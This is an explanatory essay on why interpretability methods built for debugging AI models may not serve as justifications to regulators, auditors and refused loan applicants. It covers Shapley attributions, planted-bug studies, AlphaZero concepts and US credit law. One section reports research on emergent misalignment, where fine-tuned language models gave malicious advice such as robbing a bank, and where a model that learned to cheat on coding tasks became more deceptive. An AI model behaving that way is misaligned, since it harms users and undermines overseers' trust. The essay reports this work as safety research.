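# Why explanations built for debugging AI models may fail as justifications to overseers

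## How AI models are explained, and for what purposes

Modern AI models learn their behaviour from data, and no one writes down the rules they follow. A credit model may weigh hundreds of facts about an applicant, and a large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, contains billions of adjustable numbers. A person who reads those numbers learns almost nothing about why a model refused a loan or invented a citation. Interpretability, which many researchers call explainable AI, is the study of how such models produce their outputs. An explanation, in the field's broad sense, is any output meant to show why a model behaved as it did, whether a list of important inputs, a description of the model's internal parts, or a passage of text.

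The engineers who built a credit model want explanations that help them find its faults, while a regulator or an applicant the bank turned down wants to know whether the decision was acceptable. Both groups may receive explanations from the same software, but an explanation that is good enough for the engineers may not be good enough for the regulator.

### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its influence on one output. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang et al., 2020) describes a firm that produces them for lenders, in a form such as "55% of this decision came from your age." A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have altered the decision. For example, the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant's income had been 5,000 dollars higher. To find a counterfactual, a program searches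 for the input closest to the applicant's that gets a different answer from the model. This requires a measure of distance between inputs, and a careless choice yields advice that nobody can follow, such as being younger.

Attributions and counterfactuals need only the model's inputs and outputs, while other methods use its internal activity. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and its internal activity is the long list of numbers that each layer produces. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in this activity. For example, a researcher might record a language model's activity on thousands of true and false statements, fit a classifier that separates the two groups, and apply it to a new statement. If the probe works, the information is present in the model, but the model does not necessarily use it.

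Sparse autoencoder features come from a second network, which learns to represent a model's internal activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern, or feature, tends to correspond to one concept, so one might be active on passages about drug doses and almost nowhere else. A circuit is a group of internal parts that together carry out a computation. The best-known example is the induction head, which lets a language model continue a repeated phrase. One part of the circuit tags each word with the word before it. If "Mrs Dalloway" occurred earlier and the text has just reached "Mrs" again, another part finds the word tagged with "Mrs", which is "Dalloway", and copies it.

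A chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. For example, a model asked whether a 40-minute train leaving at 9:50 arrives by 10:45 might write that it arrives at 10:30, then answer yes. Anyone can read this text, which makes it attractive as an explanation, but it is also an output of the model and may differ from the computation that produced the answer.

### The Shapley value, worked for two features

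The most common attributions in the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied were Shapley values, which come from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing a joint payoff among players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the picture of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. An employee's share is the profit that he or she adds, averaged over the groups of colleagues who might already be there. For a model, the features are the employees and the output is the profit:

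$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is a group of features that excludes feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The term in brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that the features before $i$ are exactly those in $S$ when all the features are added in random order.

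A model cannot run with half its inputs missing, so "present" needs a definition. The simplest definition uses a reference profile, which is another input, such as the data of an approved applicant. Present features keep the values of the applicant being explained, and absent features take their values from the reference profile.

Suppose a lender's model gives a refusal score of 1 to anyone with both a short credit history (feature 1) and high debt (feature 2), and 0 to everyone else. In symbols this is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, a function that Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use to show how attributions can differ without error. The applicant has both problems, so her input is (1, 1). Take as reference someone with neither, (0, 0). Then $v$ is 0 for no features, 0 for either feature alone, and 1 for both. Two features can arrive in two orders, each with weight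 one half:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12\,[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})]=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=\tfrac12$$

By symmetry $\phi_2$ is also one half. The two add up to 1, the whole difference in score between the applicant and the reference.

The explanation changes if she is compared with a different approved applicant, one who has a short history but low debt, (1, 0). With none of her features present, the score is still 0, and adding her history changes nothing because the reference already has a short one. Adding her debt raises the score to 1, whether it is added before or after her history. So $\phi_1=0$ and $\phi_2=1$. Both calculations are correct, but they compare her with different people, so the reason changes from "half your history, half your debt" to "your debt" even though the model, the applicant and the refusal are the same.

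Chen and colleagues describe a simple linear model in which, with an all-zeros reference, the attribution for being male is 0 if the data record men as 0 and −10 if they record men as 1, although the two versions of the model make identical predictions. They also describe a version of the Shapley value that fills in absent features with values typical of people who share the present features. This avoids impossible combinations of features, but it can give credit to a feature the model does not use because that feature correlates with one it does.

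Calculating the values exactly requires the model's output for every possible group of features, and twenty features form more than a million groups. Software therefore usually estimates the values or uses the structure of a particular type of model to simplify the calculation, as in the SHAP methods, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). An engineer can try several reference profiles and learn something from each, but a refused applicant normally gets one answer, based on a reference profile that someone else chose.

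### Four purposes

*Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, lists three reasons to explain a model: to improve it, to justify it, and to discover something. Improvement covers both finding a fault and changing the model in response. It helps to treat these as separate reasons, for a total of four.

In debugging, the engineers who build or run a model use explanations to decide whether it has a fault and where to look for it. In a well-known case retold in Molnar's chapter, a model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals had treated the asthma patients earlier and more aggressively, but the model had no data about treatment. Researchers caught the problem because the model was simple enough to read. A misleading explanation mostly wastes engineers' time, since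 they can alter the suspected input and run the model again. A fault that no explanation reveals does more harm, because it reaches users.

Developers use explanations to decide which training data to keep and what else to change in training. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites work in robotics that estimated how much each training example helped or harmed the robot's performance. The researchers discarded harmful demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. A mistaken explanation at this stage can introduce a defect into the model. Comparing the model before and after the change will often expose the mistake, at least in the behaviours the developers thought to test.

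Scientists read explanations to decide which hypothesis about the world to pursue. For example, one team used a model to predict almond yields from fertilizer use and other features, then extracted the learned effect of each. The danger is that an explanation can be right about the model and still lead to a false claim about orchards. It can correctly show that the model relies on fertilizer use when the real cause of higher yields is that careful growers both fertilize and prune. A field trial could establish whether fertilizer itself raises yields. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues more generally that an accurate account of what even a reliable model computes does not establish the causal structure of the thing being modeled.

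Justifications have the most varied readers. Regulators use them to decide whether to approve a medical device, auditors to decide whether a bank may deploy a model, courts to decide whether a refusal was lawful, and affected people to decide whether to complain. In some settings, such as consumer credit, the law requires the decision-maker to give reasons. Philosophers draw finer distinctions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reserves "justification" for defending the use of a model in general, and separates it from recourse, which tells people what to change next time, and contestability, which lets them challenge a decision already made. Here the word covers any account given to an overseer or affected person to show that a model or decision is acceptable under some standard. If the account is wrong, a patient may get an unsafe device, or an applicant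 may lose a loan without knowing there were grounds for appeal. Readers usually cannot rerun the model, and the account often comes from the party that wants approval, so they may never discover the error.

### What makes an explanation good enough

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. If an explanation gives debt as the reason for a refusal, but changing the debt would have made no difference, the explanation is probably unfaithful. This is not certain because researchers have several competing tests of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that choosing among them requires reasons about institutions and purposes as well as technical ones.

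An explanation is complete to the extent that it covers what matters to the question. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a heatmap that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram when the radiologist has already found it. The heatmap contains no risk factors and doesn't help the radiologist decide what to do next. Papers on attribution also use "completeness" to mean that the attributions sum to the change in output. The two halves in the loan example are complete in this arithmetical sense, but they cover only one applicant and don't show how the model treats other applicants.

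The remaining property is fitness for an audience, which is whether the intended reader can understand and use the explanation. Orgad and colleagues treat this as independent of faithfulness. Their example of a technical finding that readers can't use is "layers 7 and 9 interact together". This may be true but still useless to a developer looking for a bug, let alone a judge. The opposite failure is a fluent paragraph that everyone understands but that misdescribes the model.

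What a model computes does not depend on who is asking, so a faithful explanation should remain faithful when an engineer passes it to a regulator. It may still be inadequate for the regulator's purpose, and translating it into more familiar terms may not fix that. An engineer can do good work with one true clue, but a regulator who must approve a model needs to know about the faults that the clue does not reveal. The two may also be asking different questions. In the loan example, the answer depended partly on the choice of comparison, so an explanation that correctly answers the engineer's question may not answer the regulator's.

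### Who has used explanations

The best early evidence of how organisations use explanations is the interview study by Bhatt and colleagues, who spoke to roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and the researchers asked them what they would want from such tools. The other thirty or so, at about twenty companies and non-profits, described what their organisations had deployed.

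Most deployments served machine learning engineers, who used explanations to debug models or sanity-check them before release. Of the eight selected uses the paper tabulates, five were for engineers and three were for domain experts (loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators). None was for the people the models made decisions about. In all three expert uses, the organisations judged explanations by completeness in the arithmetical sense, citing Lundberg and Lee. Shapley values have that property by construction, so these organisations could hardly have learned from the test whether an explanation suited a loan officer.

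The interviews give several reasons for the gap. Explanations often contradicted domain experts' judgment, sometimes because the model had learned a spurious correlation. Engineers want to find such correlations, but companies are reluctant to show them to customers. Some methods were too slow, and others risked leaking private data. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, expecting those customers to resemble them, but the method kept returning outliers who affected everybody's premium. That output might have helped someone clean the data, but it was useless for explaining a premium to a policyholder.

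This evidence describes habits around 2020, mostly among members of one non-profit network, the Partnership on AI, and concerns explanations of single predictions. It leaves open whether the same methods could have served outsiders. A newer survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues found a more even mix of audiences. Of 34 users of explanation methods, 61.8% said their explanations were for machine learning researchers and practitioners, 50.0% for experts in other fields and 29.4% for non-experts, with more than one answer allowed. Debugging and model improvement was a goal for 52.9%, and compliance with regulations for 8.8%. Seven in ten respondents were academics, though, and the explanations may not have reached their intended audiences, since 44.1% of respondents reported trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. The same team used a language model to classify the claims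 of 617 papers from leading machine learning conferences. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% claimed to run a study with human users.

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability work by how actionable it is, meaning whether it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. They grade work on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies the action, and validation, which is how well evidence supports the action's usefulness. Their checklist includes naming an audience and a decision, and they list different outputs for different readers: analysis of individual data points for developers, explanations in clinical terms for clinicians, and summaries of the whole system for policymakers and auditors. They accept that exploratory research has value before anyone can act on it.

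Some of these readers can validate an explanation much more easily than others. A developer who edits a model can measure whether the unwanted behaviour went away. For policy uses, Orgad and colleagues propose asking whether a method makes oversight feasible, lowers its cost and can be understood by non-experts. These criteria are reasonable, but an explanation could meet all three and still lead an auditor to approve the wrong model. Orgad and colleagues describe the harder task, making credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, as largely unsolved, even for models whose internals are public.

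## Debugging and scientific discovery: uses that can check the result separately

An engineer who mistakes the cause of a model's error usually finds out, because her change does not fix it. She looks at an explanation for a possible cause. Then she changes something, perhaps by removing a batch of training data, and tests the model again. If the error is still there, she rules out that cause and goes back to the explanation to look for another.

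This retest makes even weak explanations worth having. Suppose a fault has ten possible causes, all equally likely, and the engineer can test one a day. Working through them in random order takes 5.5 days on average. Now suppose an explanation names the true cause with probability $p$, and she tests the named cause first. If it is the wrong one, she works through the other nine, which takes five more days on average. The expected length of the search in days is

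$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 6=6-5p$$

An explanation that is right half the time shortens the search to 3.5 days. One that is right a tenth of the time is no better than guessing, and one that is always wrong adds only half a day to the search. But a regulator who trusts an explanation that is right half the time, and cannot test it, will believe the wrong cause half the time. Orgad and colleagues add that partial insights can rule out hypotheses, so an explanation may save work without identifying the cause.

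The calculation assumes that the error disappears only when the engineer has removed its cause. But a change can suppress an error for unrelated reasons, or only in the cases she retested. The loop also starts only when an error is visible, and some faulty models pass every test their developers run.

### Bugs planted on purpose

Researchers test whether explanations reveal faults by building faults into models and then looking for them in the explanations. In an early set of such experiments, reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network learned to use the backgrounds, and when the researchers showed it backgrounds with no animals, it gave the matching label 97% of the time. They then applied fifteen feature attribution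 methods, which for images produce heatmaps of the influential regions.

The heatmaps put weight on the background. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, they scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a target built from each method's own heatmap of the background alone. Against a stricter target, with all the weight on the background and none on the animal, thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. Most of these heatmaps would have given an engineer good reason to try new backgrounds.

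Other bugs barely changed the heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on data with 10% of the labels flipped, and compared its heatmaps for mislabelled images with those of a network that had learned the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the heatmaps gave hardly any sign of the bad labels. In another test, they replaced the upper layers of a trained network with random numbers, and several methods still produced nearly the same heatmaps. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction, may suit these faults better. Orgad and colleagues cite work that used them to find mislabelled examples.

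Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and heatmaps from one of three methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. A sound model got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 across the three methods. The model that relied on backgrounds got 2, 2 and 3, with a wide spread. Most testers noticed that its heatmaps highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended it. Testers rejected the other defective models more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

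Dog breeds are familiar, and people may rely more on explanations when they can't judge the predictions themselves. But these testers, much like an overseer, could not change the background and rerun the model. The heatmaps contained the clue an engineer needed, but it was not enough to make the testers reject the model.

Ordinary testing might not have caught the fault either. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that common performance measures miss models that are right for the wrong reasons when the test data resemble the training data. If the test birds also have skies behind them, accuracy stays high and nobody has a reason to start debugging. The same paper warns that planted bugs need to be natural as well as easy for a model to learn. A forest behind every dog is an unusually regular fault, so a method that finds it may do less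 well with real ones. People also have to look at the right images, because they can see the pattern only by comparing heatmaps for different photographs.

### Practitioners and a faulty bird classifier

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, gave 18 machine learning practitioners an hour each with a faulty model. Participants were told that an intern had built the model to classify ten bird species and had then left. They had to decide whether it was ready to use and what needed fixing. In the training data, every Gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus, so the model had learned to identify the species by the cactus. It recognised pine grosbeaks by their red plumage, which only the males have. The interface offered heatmaps for single images, written lists of the features the model used for each species, and a table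 of the species it confused.

Participants found 3.5 bugs on average, together with suitable corrections, and the most successful found seven. The researchers helped with some of these finds by raising four particular failures with participants after letting them explore. The study also had no comparison group without explanations, so it is hard to say how much the explanations contributed. The corrections were specific, though, with several participants suggesting that species such as the pine grosbeak be split into separate classes for males and females.

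Different explanations helped with different faults. The written lists showed that the model associated red with pine grosbeaks in general. The model had mistaken one American goldfinch for a grosbeak because the brightness of the photograph made the yellow bird look reddish, and only the individual image revealed this.

The participants' mistakes are more informative about explanations used alone. Most started from wrong predictions and, unless the researchers nudged them, forgot that the model might also depend on a bad feature for a species it classified accurately. Some assumed that whatever the model used in correctly classified images must be relevant. Others formed a theory from a handful of images and proposed a correction without checking further. One participant decided that the model was biased by colour, found birds of several species that seemed to confirm it, and stopped looking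 for anything else. In normal work, some of these errors would show up when the corrected model performed no better. Participants in this study only described their corrections, so nothing exposed the errors.

### A bad persona inside a language model

OpenAI researchers have since used explanations to find the cause of a stranger fault. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's language model GPT-4o began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions after further training on insecure code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice in fields from health to law. One model, trained only on incorrect advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

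Wang and colleagues searched for the cause with a sparse autoencoder that split the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They gave the model 44 test questions before and after the bad training and picked out the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each feature by adding a multiple of its pattern to the internal activity while the model wrote. This left ten features that produced misaligned answers when added to the original model and reduced such answers when subtracted from the misaligned models. The strongest, which they named the toxic persona feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters.

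They propose that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. The model then also shows more of those characters' other behaviour.

The model was easy to repair. After training on about 120 examples of secure code, a model that had learned from insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. Training on correct health advice, unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%. Neither repair used the toxic persona feature, so both would have worked even if nobody had found it. Similarly, in a benchmark that Orgad and colleagues cite, prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. The successful repairs are therefore poor evidence for the persona explanation, much weaker than the steering experiments.

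Whether the repair appears to have worked also depends on the retest. An engineer who retested only the 44 questions would have concluded that both models were repaired, but the model that received health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the model that received secure code.

Other results support the explanation more directly, because the toxic persona feature gave a warning when the main test did not. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active, but the rate of misaligned answers was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared once researchers raised the share of bad examples to 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A separate model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also scored zero on the 44 questions, but the feature was more active in it, and further tests found that the model had become more deceptive.

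Even so, the first explanation was partial, because Wang and colleagues had ranked features by how much they rose, which left out any that fell. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at the features that fell most and found several that were related to helpful assistants and causally linked to good behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, two of the team, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), have continued the search for the mechanisms behind misaligned answers. An evaluator who took the first paper as the full account would have had no reason to ask about the features that fell.

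It is also unclear whether researchers who study an already misaligned model have found a cause or only a good description of the result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tries to settle this by identifying the persona's pattern before any misaligned model exists. It also compares each intervention with a random one of the same size, because disturbing a network in almost any direction can change what it writes. This evidence suggests that the persona was already in the model and became a cause of misalignment when the bad training brought it into use.

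Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly simple. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it at will, and were comparing two models separated by a short period of narrow training. Finding a fault that nobody suspects is harder.

### Explanations that can turn out wrong

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations can support reliable debugging only if they are falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could prove them wrong. A heatmap that highlights a patch of sky is not falsifiable by itself, but an engineer can derive a testable claim from it by predicting that the model will call a bird a dog if she replaces the sky with bamboo. For a claim about a model's internals, Lee and colleagues want a stable internal cause, predictable effects when someone intervenes on it, and clear criteria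 for success or failure.

Many current explanations fall short of this. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, and the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Different features can also appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used chat conversations to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods by whether the resulting claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour, and none meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two.

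Their main example is a translation model that turns "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor a man. Spanish requires a gender and the English sentence doesn't give one, so the translation is valid, but the model may have chosen the masculine because it associates doctors with men. Suppose researchers find a neuron, a single unit of the network, that is active whenever the model makes this choice. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and both readings fit the data. The model is biased under the first reading, but under the second the neuron may only record what a sentence says about someone's gender. To find out which reading is right, researchers need sentences where only one of the two applies, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor.

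This is too strict as a rule for every use of explanations in debugging. A vague hunch from a heatmap can lead an engineer to a change that works, and a retest will confirm that it worked whether or not the hunch was falsifiable. But the retest then tests the change and provides little evidence about the explanation. To know whether the change will also work on inputs she hasn't tried, the engineer needs a falsifiable explanation of why it worked. Overseers need such explanations more than engineers do, because they often have to judge how a model will behave in cases no one has tested.

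### Teaching chess grandmasters

Scientists can often test what they learn from a model without going back to the model. Chess offers a controlled version of this, because Google DeepMind's AlphaZero program reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) asked whether AlphaZero had concepts that the best human players lacked but could learn.

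They represented a concept as a direction $v$ in the program's internal activity. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many continuations and settles on one. The researchers compared the internal activity $z_t^{+}$ at each step $t$ of the chosen continuation with the activity $z_t^{-}$ at the same step of an inferior one, and solved

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every } t$$

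The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong throughout the line that AlphaZero preferred as in the alternative. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the components of $v$, keeps the concept simple. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

This produced far more candidates than anyone could study. Schut and colleagues first tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, using positions that illustrate it. They discarded 97.6% of the candidates at this stage because they had no earlier version to teach that rarely chose the same moves as the final program. They then removed 27.1% of the rest for being too easy to express in terms of human games.

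Next, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
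| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the enemy king, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural developing move.

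These results are good evidence that the players learned something from AlphaZero, but weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues accept that the first puzzles and solutions may have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They ruled out a similar possibility for the machine students by teaching some of them with random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. Answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with a very strong player and do not directly measure whether the grandmasters would win more games.

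The researchers admit that they can describe the concepts only roughly. This hardly matters for their purpose, because a player can learn a pattern from examples and use it without being able to state it. A court or regulator, however, could not accept a reason that nobody can state.

### A signal for Alzheimer's disease

A biological case has a more independent test, though a small one. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes its own work on Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model of human DNA. Prima Mente, which developed Pleiades, had used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments circulating in blood. The training group had 81 people, about half of them with a diagnosis.

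Goodfire's researchers expected the model to rely on methylation, chemical tags on DNA that earlier studies had linked to the disease. Using probes, they found information about both methylation and fragment length in the model's internal activity, but this did not establish which of the two the model used. They then trained a sparse autoencoder and traced most of the classifier's performance to nine features, all strongly correlated with fragment length.

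After reaching this explanation, they built a much simpler statistical model that used only measures of fragment length and tried it on 25 people from a different study. Its AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient than to a randomly chosen healthy person, was 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Similar models based on methylation and on the types of cell the fragments came from scored 0.55 and 0.54. A model that combined all three scored 0.84. It did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease, which suggests that the signal does not reflect brain disease in general.

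With 25 people, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation), so the ranking of the two could change in a larger group. Goodfire also notes that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected. The separate cohort partly guards against this because it differed in age, method of diagnosis and possibly laboratory conditions, but only experiments could establish a biological mechanism.

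Even if the nine features misrepresent how Pleiades works, researchers can still test whether the simple model predicts the disease in new patients. For the same reason, the simple model's success cannot prove that Goodfire explained Pleiades correctly. A scientist looking for a biomarker does not need that proof, but a regulator deciding whether to approve Pleiades itself would still need to know what Pleiades does.

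### Whether an appeal or audit is a comparable check

The refused loan applicant has no retest of this kind, though she may be able to appeal. Suppose the lender says it refused her because of her debt. A reviewer can confirm the debt figure and may even reverse the decision, but neither would show that the debt was the model's reason for refusing her. Later events won't show this either, because nobody learns whether she would have repaid a loan she never received. Appeals also come only from people who suspect a mistake.

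Counterfactual explanations are a partial exception. If the lender tells the applicant that an extra 5,000 dollars of income would have changed the result, she can test this by applying again when she earns it. But that may take her years, while an engineer can run a test in an afternoon. By the time she reapplies, the lender may have replaced the model and her other circumstances may have changed, so a second refusal would not show that the first explanation was wrong.

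An auditor who can run the model is in a better position, because she can lower the applicant's debt, leave everything else alone and see whether the answer changes. For the claim that debt caused this refusal, her check is as good as the engineer's. But many justifications involve broader claims, for example that the model does not treat women worse than men. Bias of this kind, like the bias in the translation example, may be invisible in any single decision, so she needs many cases. She also needs to choose them herself, because the lender could choose ones it already knows the model handles well.

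Even a thorough audit of this kind checks only what the model does. Rerunning the model can establish that an applicant's debt changed its decision, but the law determines whether a lender may refuse her for that reason and how much it must tell her.

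## What the law asks for, and who chooses the explanation

Suppose the auditor's reruns show that an applicant's postcode, not her debt, caused the refusal. Whether the lender may refuse people on that basis depends on the rules that apply to it and on who lives in each postcode.

### Causes and justifying reasons

A justifying reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision under some standard, such as a law or a bank's lending policy. A loan applicant's postcode may have raised her refusal score and still be an unacceptable reason to refuse her, for instance if it stands in for race. Conversely, a lender may tell her truthfully that she has too much debt, which would be a lawful ground for refusal, even though her debt did not affect the score. To justify the refusal, the lender needs a factor that affected the score and is an acceptable ground for refusal under the relevant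 standard.

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that explanation methods describe causes and cannot supply justifying reasons. For example, a method can show that a model gave an applicant's postcode a large weight. If she asks why, the answer is that the weight made the model's predictions more accurate during training. If she then asks why accuracy on those data should decide her application, only the people who chose the data, the features and the balance between different kinds of error can answer her. McDermid and colleagues therefore want developers to explain these decisions along with the model, starting with how they chose and prepared the training data.

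Some explanations may give neither a cause nor a reason. In a 2022 panel discussion, summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, Boris Babic of the University of Toronto imagined a judge who denies a prisoner parole and a court clerk who explains the decision by saying that the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. Babic was criticising methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex one near a single case and presents the simple model's weights as the explanation. He argued that such an explanation is a rationale made up afterwards, and that others would fit equally well.

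Proxies make the distinction harder to apply. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that the rent and employment records lenders use can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). An explanation that names "rental history" may describe the model perfectly and give what sounds like a sensible reason for refusing a loan. To find out whether rental history works as a proxy for race, an auditor has to compare it across racial groups, and the model may never have received data on race. An engineer fixing a wrong prediction can usually ignore this, because she needs only the cause.

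### US adverse action notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending on grounds that include race, sex and age. It also entitles refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, the adverse action notice must give the principal reasons for the refusal, and a lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

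The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives to be faithful. They must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a person made the decision, the reasons must be factors that person reviewed. If a lender scores applications first and then has staff review those that pass, an applicant who fails at the second stage must get the reviewers' reasons, even if the score used some of the same facts. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as the reason.

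The notice can be very short, though. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of the more informative "too short a period of residence." The applicant then cannot tell whether another year at the same address would have been enough. The CFPB doesn't require a specific number of reasons but advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

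This is mostly a duty to disclose causes. The official interpretation gives the example of a lender whose scoring system uses the age of the applicant's car. If the car's age was an actual reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. The ban on discrimination separately governs which factors the lender may use. The two rules are connected, because a lender that must write "postcode" on a notice has a motive to take postcodes out of the model. Courts and Congress had this effect in mind, along with helping applicants correct errors and improve their credit.

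The lender also has some choice over which causes to name. For scoring systems, the CFPB describes two acceptable ways to select reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Either way, the factors on which she falls furthest short become the reasons. The two methods can give different answers, as in this invented scorecard with a pass mark of 130 points:

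| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 40 | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Time in job | 10 | 28 | 18 | 30 | 20 |
| Existing debt | 30 | 45 | 15 | 60 | 30 |
| Time at address | 15 | 20 | 5 | 44 | 29 |
| Total | 75 | 133 | | 179 | |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method yields payment history and time in job, while the second yields existing debt and time at address. The two notices share no reasons, yet each comes from a method the CFPB accepts and describes factors the lender actually scored. A lender with four factors could avoid the problem by listing them all, but one with thirty has to leave most of them out.

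The same choice came up with Shapley values, where changing the reference profile changed the explanation from "half your history, half your debt" to "your debt". The scorecard is much simpler than most machine learning models because it adds up a separate score for each factor. When a model's factors interact, there are no separate scores to compare, so the lender first needs an attribution method to produce them, and using one requires further choices.

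Other laws give the same applicant different information. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. The CFPB warns that listing these factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal, because they explain the score and not the lender's decision. PYMNTS notes that an applicant's rights over a rental record depend on how the lender obtained it. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) describes a state law, effective January 1, 2027, that requires banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and let them correct inaccuracies. An applicant with the full list can spot an error in a field that would not have appeared in any notice, but she can't tell from the list which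 fields mattered.

### The withdrawn guidance and the 2026 rule

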